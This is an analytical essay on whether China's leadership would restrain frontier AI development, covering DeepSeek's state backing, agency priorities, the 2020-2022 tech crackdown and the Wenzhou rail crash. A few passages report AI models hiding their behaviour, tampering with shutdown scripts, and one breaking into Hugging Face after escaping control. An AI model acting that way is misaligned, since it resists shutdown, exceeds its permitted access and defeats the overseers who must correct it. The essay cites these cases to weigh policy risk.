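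DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). An analyst cited in the article links the company's need for computing power to the growing size of AI models. The analyst estimates that DeepSeek's models in training have passed 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that most leading Chinese models should reach 5 to 8 trillion next year, with a few possibly reaching 10 trillion. Spending on computing could rise several times over, by the analyst's estimate.

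DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in October 2026, with computing power as the main priority. If it spent a tenth of this on a data centre in Ulanqab, the project would be worth about 10.5 billion yuan. Much of the money would go on chips made elsewhere, but the city could still expect construction work, electricity sales and tax revenue. If Beijing then capped models at 2 trillion parameters, the data centre could still answer users' questions, but Ulanqab would lose a large part of the case for expanding it. Its leaders would have good reason to complain to the provincial government, and the province to the planners in Beijing.

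The armed forces also have an interest in AI development. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises the army's transition to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. The plan also promises to speed up the development of unmanned combat forces and to make it easier for the military to adopt advanced civilian technology, so a limit on civilian laboratories could eventually affect the army.

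### DeepSeek as a national champion

No company has more of this support than DeepSeek. Before January 2025 it was a little-known laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Singer and colleagues recount that within weeks of R1's release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Local governments, hospitals and state-owned companies rushed to announce that they were using DeepSeek's models. Press reports at the time said that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely.

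The leadership has since endorsed the open release of model weights, the approach that made DeepSeek famous. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi urged other countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

The Chinese state took an interest in DeepSeek before it invested in the company. DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion. That made it China's most valuable AI start-up (Li 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). State investors provided only about 2 percent of the money. Liang kept control of the company and repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to building AGI (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

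In the October round their share was about 27 percent. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi has summarised the details. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two large financial firms, CICC and CITIC Securities, each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund put in 1 billion, the same as in June. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that both telecoms companies appeared in registration records the following month.

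State investors' 27 percent share comes to about 28.5 billion yuan. With the roughly 1 billion they invested in June, they have put nearly 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek, or about 19 percent of what it raised in the two rounds. Private companies supplied more, including 10 billion yuan from Tencent in each round.

This support gives DeepSeek some protection. Publicly halting its work would embarrass the leaders who invited Liang to meet them and cost state-owned companies money. A CAC official who had doubts about DeepSeek's next model would be unwise to stop it without backing from senior officials. If Beijing wanted to make an example of one developer, it would probably choose a company with less political support.

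DeepSeek's status probably shields it from ministries and local governments but exposes it more to the top leadership. Its state investors answer to the Party and could not easily defend it against a decision of the Politburo Standing Committee. Their presence also gives the leadership more ways to find out what the company is doing and to press Liang in private. Liang may have kept control under the company's own rules, but that would matter little if Xi wanted a model delayed.

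The leadership could use its influence over Liang to slow his work, but so far it appears to have used it mainly to help him speed up. The new state investors were paying for more computing power. If the reports of travel limits are right, the limits were most likely meant to keep valuable people and secrets in China, since stopping researchers from going abroad does not make a model safer. DeepSeek did publish its stricter rules for releasing models about five weeks after the details of the October round became known, but no public evidence connects the two events.

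### Why the plans could bend

People who expect restraint can reasonably reply that the Party has disciplined favoured industries before, most famously in its crackdown on internet companies from 2020 to 2022. Those companies also had rich investors, grateful local governments and a place in national plans. State investment may even make losses easier to impose, because state-owned investors such as China Mobile and China Life would not sue the government.

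The plans are easier to change than their language suggests. The five-year plan includes a mid-term evaluation and a procedure for revising targets, in which the State Council proposes a change and the Central Committee and then the legislature's standing committee approve it. Officials might not even need to revise the AI goals. They could satisfy a promise to explore "pathways towards general AI" with research that doesn't involve training a dangerous model, and they could meet the AI Plus targets through higher sales of smart phones and smart cars.

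Planners already have an economic reason to restrain some AI investment. Chen raises the possibility that state money could harm the economy by creating overcapacity, with too many producers for too few customers. In the five-year plan, the government calls for the "orderly development" of computing infrastructure and warns against building public projects too far ahead of demand. It also promises a way to end industrial policies that are no longer needed. A local data centre could therefore lose its funding even if leaders' views on AI risk had not changed.

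But discipline of this kind might speed up frontier AI. If planners cancelled twenty half-used data centres and sent the chips to DeepSeek and Alibaba, local governments would lose money and the best Chinese laboratories could train larger models. Evidence that Beijing can cut waste in the AI industry therefore does not show that it would limit the most capable models.

The interests described here would discourage restraint but not prevent it. Mayors can find other projects, and the state can cover its investors' losses. The 2017 plan's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is harder to set aside. If China stopped training stronger models while American companies continued, it would give up its chance of reaching that goal, and no revised target or compensation from Beijing could make up for that. García Herrero's argument is most persuasive here, because leaders who expect to overtake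 their rival would have to be very frightened of their own models to stop first.

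## The case that Beijing would control AI's use but not its power

Some observers think Beijing would strictly limit what AI says, who holds it and where it goes, but still let Chinese laboratories build the most powerful models they can. They believe the Party worries less about AI itself than about what people might do with it.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) sets out this reading most fully. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that studies technological competition, and wrote the essay a few days after Xi's September visit to Washington. Lee writes that Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them, while the main Chinese argument is about control and speed. In Lee's account, the leadership's immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken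 the Party's command over information, data and social order. The leadership also wants speed, both in the country's adoption of AI and in the improvement of the models.

If Lee is right, China could have a fierce internal argument about AI that barely affects frontier training. Filters on answers and limits on foreign services hinder companies that want to launch products and local governments that want to use them, but they are much less of a hindrance to a laboratory training its next model.

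### The agencies on each side

In Lee's account, the two priorities map "imperfectly" onto the bureaucracy. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security, which handles domestic political security as well as foreign espionage, are on the side of control. The NDRC and MIIT, the main agencies behind AI Plus, favour speed, as do local officials who want computing centres and adoption figures to show their superiors.

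The two sides overlap in practice. MIIT co-issued the rules on labelling AI-made content, and the CAC supervises the committee whose safety framework calls AI development the "first priority". The NDRC co-signs regulations that limit the technology it promotes. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, recently said no single company, industry or country could tackle AI safety alone. All these agencies answer to the same Party leadership, so Lee's division is useful for guessing which worries each agency will raise, but not which agency would prevail with that leadership.

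Neither side has much reason to argue that a model is too capable. Lee finds that concern in a smaller community, which includes academics, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and, to some extent, MOST, which jointly issued the trial rules on ethics review. This community appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Lee also sees little in the armed forces' public doctrine to suggest a constituency for restraint. Developers' most immediate concern is usually losing business for breaking a rule, especially one on political content, so they will find it hard to put preventing a distant catastrophe first.

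Recent law also deals mostly with use. In an article on Qiushi's website, the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng describes an opinion that China's Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. Under the opinion, judges are to treat an identifiable digital likeness made and used without the person's consent as an infringement of that person's rights, and providers are liable if they fail to act in time after being notified of harmful output. The revised Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for network operators, for security failures with especially grave consequences, to 10 million yuan, about one ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in October. A fine of this size would hardly discourage a well-funded laboratory from training a larger model, though the Party has much harsher measures than fines available.

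### Chen Yixin's six risks

Lee's best evidence is state security minister Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. Chen starts with Xi's guidance on AI and its development. In Cowhig's English translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), he calls AI a strategic industry, innovation its "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", and says China should make a "systemic leap" in its AI capabilities.

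Chen then describes six risks, which the financial site JRJ reproduces in Chinese in this order:

1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. Chen warns that hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which threatens the political system and its ideology. Lee adds that Chen worries about a convincing fake of a senior leader setting off unrest.

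2. **Cyberattack.** Chen says that AI is automating both attack and defence, and names Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products. Chen also mentions the open-source agents nicknamed "lobsters", which became a craze in early 2026 and which outsiders can hijack remotely.

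4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use blacklists, export controls and closed models to hold others back.

5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision, and the law keeps falling behind.

6. **War.** The side whose algorithms see, judge and strike more accurately will have the initiative. Chen's example is the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

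Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. Most of them come from people: propagandists, hackers, spies, foreign governments and enemy armies. Even the hijacked agents follow someone's instructions. The fifth risk comes closest to a problem with the machines themselves, but Chen's concern there is bias, public trust and legal responsibility.

A cap on the power of Chinese models would do little to reduce most of these dangers. People can make convincing fakes with existing models. From Chen's point of view, a cap would worsen the threats from foreign hackers, monopolies and armies, because China would have weaker defences and depend more on others. A security minister who believes these dangers are real has good reason to want both tighter control and stronger Chinese AI.

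Chen's proposals fit that reading. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also calls for more research into AI's basic principles and key technologies, including chips and software, and for faster work on laws that cover AI from research to use. Lee's account adds stronger Party leadership and tighter management of data and online information. None of these measures is a slowdown, and better chips would speed up Chinese laboratories. Only the laws could later include a limit on training, since they would cover research and development. The day after the essay came out, Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, set Chen's warnings beside Beijing's refusal to slow down, and Chen's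 proposals make the two look quite consistent.

Still, Chen's priorities don't necessarily reflect those of the whole leadership. He runs an intelligence service, so his job is to look for enemies. Less than two weeks earlier, the CAC had given its own list of five kinds of AI risk, according to China News Service's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Lee cites that report as evidence that the CAC recognises loss of control and the biological dangers of AI. Chen may have left out loss of control because he considers it another agency's responsibility.

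### Would the Party fear a machine that nobody controls?

The main difficulty for the view that Beijing cares only about AI's use is that a machine nobody controls would also be outside the Party's control. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering but have "little incentive to let autonomous machines run wild" if the Party's grip is at stake. Thorbecke had stressed a different fear in September. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) described Beijing's "more immediate nightmare" as people using AI to tear society apart. Beijing could hold both fears, worrying about rumours this year and rogue machines later.

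There is some evidence that Beijing now fears rogue AI. In the same week as Chen's essay, *China Cyberspace* published a long review of China's cybersecurity work that described two American incidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI model that had got out of control broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In August OpenAI slowed part of its work on a model called Astra because it might have reached a "critical" safety threshold. The review presented both as challenges for AI development. It also quoted Xi telling a Politburo study session in early 2026 to prepare for new risks, listing "technology out of control" (技术失控) before ethical failures and misuse of data. Xi was speaking about technology in general, but he was speaking to China's own leaders, which makes it harder to dismiss his July warning about loss of control as something he said for foreign guests.

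But the magazine's account of the Hugging Face break-in conveniently favored Chinese AI. According to the magazine, the victims asked closed American models for help, the models refused because of rigid safety settings, and Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 resolved the crisis. A reader would conclude that runaway AI is real and American, and that capable Chinese models are part of the solution.

Officials can also fear losing control of AI and still expect to deal with it after it happens. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents also assume that people can keep control, but by milder means. The Straits Times reports that they list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should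 keep the final decision over what an agent does. Xinhua, explaining Xi's July speech, wrote that making AI safe and controllable was not meant to shackle its development.

This confidence is reasonable for a chatbot running in a known data centre in Guizhou, but much less so for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, many of them abroad. An off-switch is also not much help if a system hides what it is doing until the damage is done, and TC260 has collected cases of models that hid their behaviour or tampered with a shutdown script. If officials came to doubt that they could regain control afterwards, they could keep it only by preventing certain models from being built. The Party's obsession with control would then give it a reason to restrain AI capabilities.

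It is unclear how close anyone in China is to that conclusion. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. People who expect AI to be only about as capable as they are may well think ordinary policing is enough. If officials share this expectation, they could keep warning about loss of control for years without capping AI's power.

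Beliefs of this kind can change, though. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to see climate change as a danger in itself, with a turning point in the late 2000s. Chan says energy security alone would not explain why China is trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. He thinks AI safety would likewise have to become a domestic priority instead of something foreigners ask for. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because China can replace a coal plant with solar panels and still have electricity, but a laboratory that gives up a frontier model has no obvious substitute.

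On the evidence of late 2026, Lee's reading describes Beijing's present behaviour better than the other two. It explains how the warnings and the investment can both be sincere and have grown together. It less reliably predicts what the leadership would do after a serious safety scare, because it assumes officials will still believe that AI will stay controllable.

### Where the three views part

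In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in the United States: America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The weakest premise is that China won't. Whether it is true depends on several disputes among those who expect Beijing to act on catastrophic risk, those who think development comes first, and those who share Lee's reading.

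- **Do past crackdowns transfer to AI?** Those who expect Beijing to act see the campaign against internet companies as proof that it can discipline a favoured industry. Those who put development first reply that the leadership needs frontier AI far more than it needed those companies. Lee's reading suggests a crackdown on how AI companies behave, with their research left alone.

- **What did past safety failures lead to?** A long halt after an accident would suggest that Beijing will pay for safety with lost growth. A quick restart under new rules would suggest that it mainly wants to make growth safe enough to continue.

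- **Do content rules slow capability?** If they do, Beijing already accepts some loss of capability for the sake of control. If they don't, they are good evidence for Lee and weak evidence that Beijing would ever cap training.

- **What does American pressure do?** It might make Chinese leaders more afraid of falling behind, and so less willing to stop.

- **Would Beijing join a mutual slowdown?** Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set the standards. A refusal of American terms could then leave room for others. Those who put development first expect it to refuse any terms that fix its place behind the United States.

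- **Would it close open weights?** Lee's reading makes this one of the likelier forms of restraint, since it limits who holds a model without limiting how good the model is. But it would also cost China foreign users and influence.

- **Could it detect danger in time?** Even a leadership willing to halt a model would need someone to test it, recognise the danger and report it upwards before the company released the weights. On this point all three views could be wrong about the outcome while being right about what the leaders want.

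## What the 2020 to 2022 technology crackdown shows

Between November 2020 and July 2022, Chinese authorities stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined the biggest online retailer a record sum, removed the main ride-hailing app from app stores and closed most of the companies that tutored schoolchildren. People who expect Beijing to restrain AI often cite this campaign. It is the best recent evidence that the Party can halt, fine, restructure or redirect an industry quickly and without court challenge. But none of these actions was a response to a company's technology being too powerful. The campaign's relevance to AI depends on why the leadership acted and how it reacted to the economic cost.

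### Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran a payment app and offered consumer credit. It planned to start trading in Shanghai on 5 November 2020, after a share sale worth about $37 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told a summit in Shanghai that China's regulatory system was stifling innovation. Regulators then began compiling reports on Ant, including one on how its virtual credit card encouraged poor and young people to build up debt. The State Council's general office sent Xi and other leaders a report on public reaction to the speech. Xi personally decided to stop the sale, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gadgets 360 (2020) relayed.

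On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives, as China Daily's *Ant Group's IPO suspended* reports. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day, ten days after the speech. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives a one-paragraph official explanation, which cites the summons and a change in the regulatory environment and concludes that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing.

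Ma's insult probably affected the timing, but regulators also had a real concern about Ant's lending. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang writes in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) that Ant had labelled itself a technology company instead of a financial institution to exploit gaps between regulators.

The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority, raided Alibaba next, on 24 December 2020. On 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forbidding merchants to sell on rival sites. The fine was a record, but Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021) points out that it was 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 revenue in China, below the legal maximum of 10 percent and the 8 percent that the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid. The Alibaba investigation took four months, compared with 15 for Qualcomm's.

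The case moved quickly partly because Alibaba did not contest it. The company gave up its right to comment, mount a defence or ask for a hearing, and the authority issued its decision four days after presenting its objections, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Alibaba then thanked the regulators. It had to draw up a plan to meet 16 further requirements, some unrelated to the offence, and report on its compliance for three years. On 13 April officials called in 34 other internet companies, including Tencent and Baidu, and gave them a month to correct similar practices.

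### Didi, tutoring and video games

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after ignoring official advice to wait. Two days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a cybersecurity review of Didi. On 4 July, the CAC ordered China's app stores to remove the app on national security grounds, the South China Morning Post reported.

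A year later, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan and two executives 1 million yuan each, according to the decision and answers to journalists translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022). It cited 16 violations, such as collecting facial recognition data from passengers and screenshots from their phones. It also accused the company of "feigning compliance" with regulators. It said Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security, but declined to give details because the matter was secret. Didi's disobedience over the listing was probably as important as the data violations, since the CAC said these had begun in 2015, years before the listing.

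In the tutoring case, the order came from the top of the Party and government. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the "double reduction" policy, which took effect the same day. According to WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021), companies that taught school subjects had to become non-profit organisations. They could not raise money on stock markets, accept foreign investment, or teach at weekends or in school holidays, and local governments could not approve new ones. The stated aims were to ease the burden on pupils and anxious parents and to reduce inequality. WilmerHale suspects that officials also wanted to keep out unapproved curricula and foreign content.

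By early 2022 the number of tutoring companies with physical premises had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online ones from 263 to 34, according to education ministry figures in *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou, 2022). All 25 listed companies had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school pupils.

The policy was much less successful with families. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed households and compared places where officials enforced the policy more and less strictly. The paper found that the policy increased enrolment in private tutoring and household spending on it. Presumably many parents replaced the companies with individual tutors, who are harder for officials to find and stop.

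Video games were the mildest case. At the end of August 2021 the National Press and Publication Administration, which answers to the Party's propaganda department, limited under-18s to one hour of online play a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The rule took effect within two days. Officials said they wanted to prevent addiction, and a state newspaper had just compared games to opium. The same agency approved no new games from late July 2021 until April 2022, and never announced that it had stopped.

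The licence freeze is perhaps the closest precedent for AI. Games need a licence before they go on sale, so the agency could halt new releases by approving nothing. The CAC could do the same with filings for AI models. As with games, though, this would delay the sale of finished products while developers went on making new ones.

### The cost, and how the campaign ended

Estimates of the stock market losses vary with the date and the companies included. By early July 2021, an index of 30 technology companies had lost at least $616 billion since its February peak, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhang's book on the crackdown, *High Wire*, puts the loss at $2 trillion by March 2022. A July 2023 article in Inquirer Business was headlined *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech*. Rising American interest rates and China's pandemic lockdowns, as well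 as regulation, contributed to the losses in 2022.

Fines on Alibaba, Didi, Ant and Tencent came to about 36 billion yuan, or a little over $5 billion, which is about half of one percent of the $1.1 trillion lost. Investors were mostly reacting to what the government might do next. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang says any negative policy signal can make technology shares plummet because investors doubt that companies can resist the state.

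The effects on employment and investment were also large. The Edge Singapore reports that the internet sector cut about 216,800 jobs between July 2021 and mid-March 2022, and that its financing in the first quarter of 2022 was 76.7 percent lower than a year earlier. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used online job advertisements and company registrations to measure the effect of the tutoring ban. Within four months, job postings by tutoring companies fell by 89 percent and their closure rate tripled. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, a summary of the work by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), estimates a loss of more than three million job openings in those four months and at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. Arts and sports training also suffered, although the government had not targeted it.

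The change in venture investing lasted longer. By 2024 private investors were leaving and state funds supplied about 80 percent of the market's capital, according to Fortune (2024). These funds wanted guaranteed returns, which pushed fund managers towards safe projects or Beijing's established priorities. The crackdown can explain only part of this, since state money already dominated Chinese private equity in 2021.

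The leadership started to retreat while some cases were still open. In March 2022, with share prices collapsing, Vice-Premier Liu He promised that regulators would finish their work on the internet platforms soon and behave more predictably. In April the Politburo promised to support the platforms. On 7 July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan and Tencent 2.99 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that investors took the fines as a sign that the crackdown was over, and that shares in Alibaba rose by more than 6 percent. Officials said they would now move to "normalised supervision", according to Central Banking's *Chinese regulators impose fines on Ant Group and Tenpay*.

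They had also become more sensitive to the markets. In December 2023 the games regulator published draft limits on players' spending. Tencent and its rival NetEase lost tens of billions of dollars in market value within a day, and a month later the draft was no longer on the regulator's website.

On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and encouraged them to invest and grow. Ma sat in the front row, and DeepSeek's founder also attended. Most of the speakers ran companies that make physical products, such as Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree.

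Regulators still use their powers. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes a campaign against destructive competition between platforms, with a list of 49 prohibited practices. Since October 2025 the authorities have tested it on hotels and restaurants. Companies can read the list and prepare, which Ant could not do in 2020.

### Why Beijing acts late and then too hard

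Alibaba grew for two decades, and regulators let it buy other companies with little scrutiny. Then, within months, officials decided it was a danger. Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* explains this pattern by what leaders, regulators and companies each know and want. Top leaders have enormous power but little time or expertise, so they leave regulation to specialised agencies, whose officials depend on their superiors for promotion. While the leaders are promoting an industry, an official who restrains it may be blamed for lost growth, so agencies hold back and report little bad news to those above them. Companies use the delay to lobby, attract well-connected investors and exploit rivalries between agencies. Customers and workers are harmed, but censorship makes it hard for them to complain.

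Problems can then grow until they threaten social stability and the leaders step in. At that point officials have the opposite incentive, as each agency wants to show zeal and extend its powers. Companies rarely sue, and judges rarely stop an agency. Zhang contrasts this with the United States, where a federal judge dismissed two antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021 despite strong public pressure to regulate the company.

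Zhang thinks the same thing happened with Covid-19. Local officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks, and once the central leadership acted, the whole country went into severe lockdowns.

*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) extends the argument to AI. The state sets AI policy, invests in the companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it lacks a strong commitment to strict rules. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public but leave out companies' internal use and much of their research. Zhang warns that a late response could be extremely difficult or costly to reverse. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* warns more starkly that by the time top policymakers see the full harm, it could be too late to act effectively.

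The theory needs some adjusting for 2026, because China's leaders have heard a good deal about AI risk before any disaster at home. But they could know that AI can misbehave and still not learn that a particular Chinese laboratory's new model did something alarming last week. The engineers, investors and city officials who would hear about it first would have much the same reasons to keep quiet as the officials in Wuhan.

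Zhang's account is also better at explaining crackdowns afterwards than at predicting their timing. Regulators might have tolerated Ant for another year if Ma's speech had been less critical of them. Still, if Zhang is broadly right, the leadership would probably do little about AI for years and then order a sudden stop, broader than the danger required, rather than introduce a modest limit on capabilities in good time.

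### Any company, or only the ones it could spare?

One reading of the crackdown is that the party-state can stop any company at will. Ant had powerful investors and Alibaba was a national success story, but neither could resist. Didi had American shareholders, and regulators still had its app removed from app stores. An AI company would probably be no better protected if Xi wanted it to stop.

On the other reading, the leadership chose industries whose decline it could tolerate. Hofman (2021) argued that China wanted to move its technology sector away from the consumer internet and towards "hard tech", a loose term for fields such as chips, robotics, advanced manufacturing and AI. Zhang reports that private and state-backed investors increasingly turned to such fields after the crackdown. Alibaba and Tencent continued their AI research throughout the crackdown. Xi's choice of speakers in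 2025 also suggests that he values companies that build things more than clothing retailers or meal delivery companies.

Both readings may understate other motives. Zhang cites two China specialists, Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, who think the campaign gave officials a chance to prove their loyalty and competence before the 2022 Party congress. Its defenders saw it as an overdue attempt to curb monopolies and inequality, much like efforts in Europe and the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China's Big Tech crackdown* reports that the Party had also called for curbs on the "irrational expansion of capital". None of these motives would naturally lead to a limit on AI capabilities.

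The two readings are compatible. The Party could stop any company, but it mostly targeted those whose decline would not weaken China technologically. The crackdown is therefore strong evidence that Beijing could stop an AI laboratory, but weak evidence that it would want to.

However, the leadership can change its view of which industries it can spare. Zhang writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the Party saw internet platforms as a new source of growth that could help shift the economy from investment to consumption. Ten years before the crackdown, someone might have argued that Beijing would never risk damaging Alibaba, for much the same reasons people now give about DeepSeek. Beijing has stronger reasons to protect AI because of its military uses and the rivalry with the United States, but AI's place in today's plans does not guarantee that this protection will last.

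### Stopping a training run

In some ways a halt to model training would be easier to order than the tutoring ban. Officials would have to deal with perhaps seven leading developers and their suppliers of computing power, whereas the tutoring ban covered 124,000 companies. Large data centres are hard to hide, and state-owned grid companies know how much electricity they use. A model still in training has no customers, so a halt would not strand passengers or upset parents. The state also has less visible ways to pressure companies than it had in 2020. Zhang describes "golden shares", stakes that state funds or companies take in key subsidiaries of large technology companies to gain more say over content and business decisions.

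Checking that the laboratories obeyed would be harder. Anyone with a phone could see that Didi's app was gone from app stores. A data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one answering users' questions, which developers would presumably still be allowed to do. A company could split a training run between sites or rent computers abroad. Its researchers could also keep looking for better training methods, which make models stronger without more chips. The CAC accused Didi of feigning compliance even though Didi was running a public service, and a laboratory would have far more opportunity to hide an experiment that only its own staff could see. Parents' response to the tutoring ban also suggests that enforcement would be difficult, since tutoring continued after the visible companies closed.

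Regulators may also have to act earlier with AI than they did in the crackdown. They knew the date of Ant's listing and could wait until two days before it to stop it. They would have a similar opportunity before an AI model's release, but a model could escape human control inside the laboratory before anyone applied to release it. An order to stop would also come too late for weights already published, whereas the CAC could block new downloads of Didi's app at any time.

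A halt to frontier AI development might also have to last for years. Officials began to ease the technology crackdown about 16 months after they stopped Ant's share listing, as the losses mounted. The tutoring rules and the limits on children's gaming survived, so Beijing can keep up a restriction it cares about. But a lasting limit on AI would need the leadership's attention long after the original scare, while developers and local governments lobbied to end it.

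The biggest difference between the crackdown and a halt to frontier AI development is that a halt could help a foreign rival. China's internet controls had long shielded its technology companies from foreign competition, so American companies could not move in when regulators weakened the Chinese ones. Passengers who could not download Didi used other Chinese apps, and limiting teenagers' gaming gave no foreign power an advantage. If all of China's leading laboratories stopped training, American laboratories would pull further ahead in a technology that both governments consider vital to their security. Stopping a single laboratory after an alarming incident would set China back much less, because its Chinese competitors could continue, so the crackdown is a better precedent for that kind of halt than for a nationwide one.

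## What Beijing did after failures in rail, nuclear power and gene editing

Three cases from before Beijing's 2020 crackdown on its internet companies are closer to the kind of failure people fear from AI: a high-speed train crash in July 2011, the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, and the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018. The crackdown did not follow injuries from a faulty machine.

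Rail is the hardest test of the three because high-speed trains then had roughly the status that frontier AI has now. The Associated Press (2011) called the network a prestige project for the Party, meant to show off China's technology. The railway ministry planned to invest 2.8 trillion yuan between 2011 and 2015, and more than 30 listed companies expected a share of the work, according to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2011).

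### The collision at Wenzhou

On the evening of 23 July 2011, two trains bound for Fuzhou, D3115 and D301, were running late through a thunderstorm near Wenzhou, on China's east coast. Together they carried about 1,600 people.

Railways divide a line into sections and normally allow only one train into each. An electric current in the rails, called a track circuit, shows whether a section is occupied, because a train's wheels change the current. Equipment at a nearby station reads the circuits and controls the signals. It is supposed to be fail-safe, which means that any fault should turn the signal red. The equipment at Wenzhou South station was not. Railway Gazette summarised the official findings on what happened next:

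1. Lightning had blown a fuse in the station's signalling equipment, a model called LKD2-T1. The equipment could no longer detect trains on part of the line and gave a green signal for it.
2. A technician noticed three faulty signals but missed a fourth, which was the one giving the false green.
3. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains during up to 50 lightning strikes a minute, knew that some signals were faulty. The dispatcher let D3115 proceed and told its driver to continue by sight, at under 20 km/h, on meeting a red light.
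4. The automatic protection system on D3115 stopped the train inside the faulty section. For more than seven minutes the driver tried to override it and could not reach the dispatcher by radio. The control centre's display showed an empty track.
5. The dispatcher sent D301 down the same line.
6. D3115 finally moved and entered a section with a working circuit, so it reappeared on the display. Staff tried to warn the driver of D301 by radio, but less than a minute later D301 ran into the back of D3115.

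Four coaches fell from a viaduct. Forty people died, and counts of the injured range from 172 to more than 192.

Lightning is common in eastern China, so the more troubling question was how such equipment had come into use. Han, who covered the investigation for the news service China Features, writes that the institute behind the LKD2-T1 never set up a formal development team for it or tested it comprehensively. The institute's parent company neglected its duty to oversee the work. The railway ministry, which then both ran and regulated the railways, let the equipment be installed at Wenzhou South without sufficient testing.

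### The buried carriage

Soon after the crash, workers broke up some of the wreckage with excavators and buried it beside the viaduct. Internet users asked why anyone would bury the main evidence. A railway employee told the Zhengzhou Evening News that nobody had meant to destroy it. The employee said the ground under the viaduct was too cramped for heavy rescue machinery, so crews had dug a large pit and pushed the front of the train and some broken parts into it. The employee added that crews had also buried wreckage after a 2008 crash, though investigators had collected their evidence first then.

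People caught up in the accident also complained that crews had cleared the track while the search was still going on, and had reopened the line before the end of the 72 hours in which rescuers most often find survivors. The haste looked especially bad because rescuers had found a two-year-old girl alive 21 hours after the crash.

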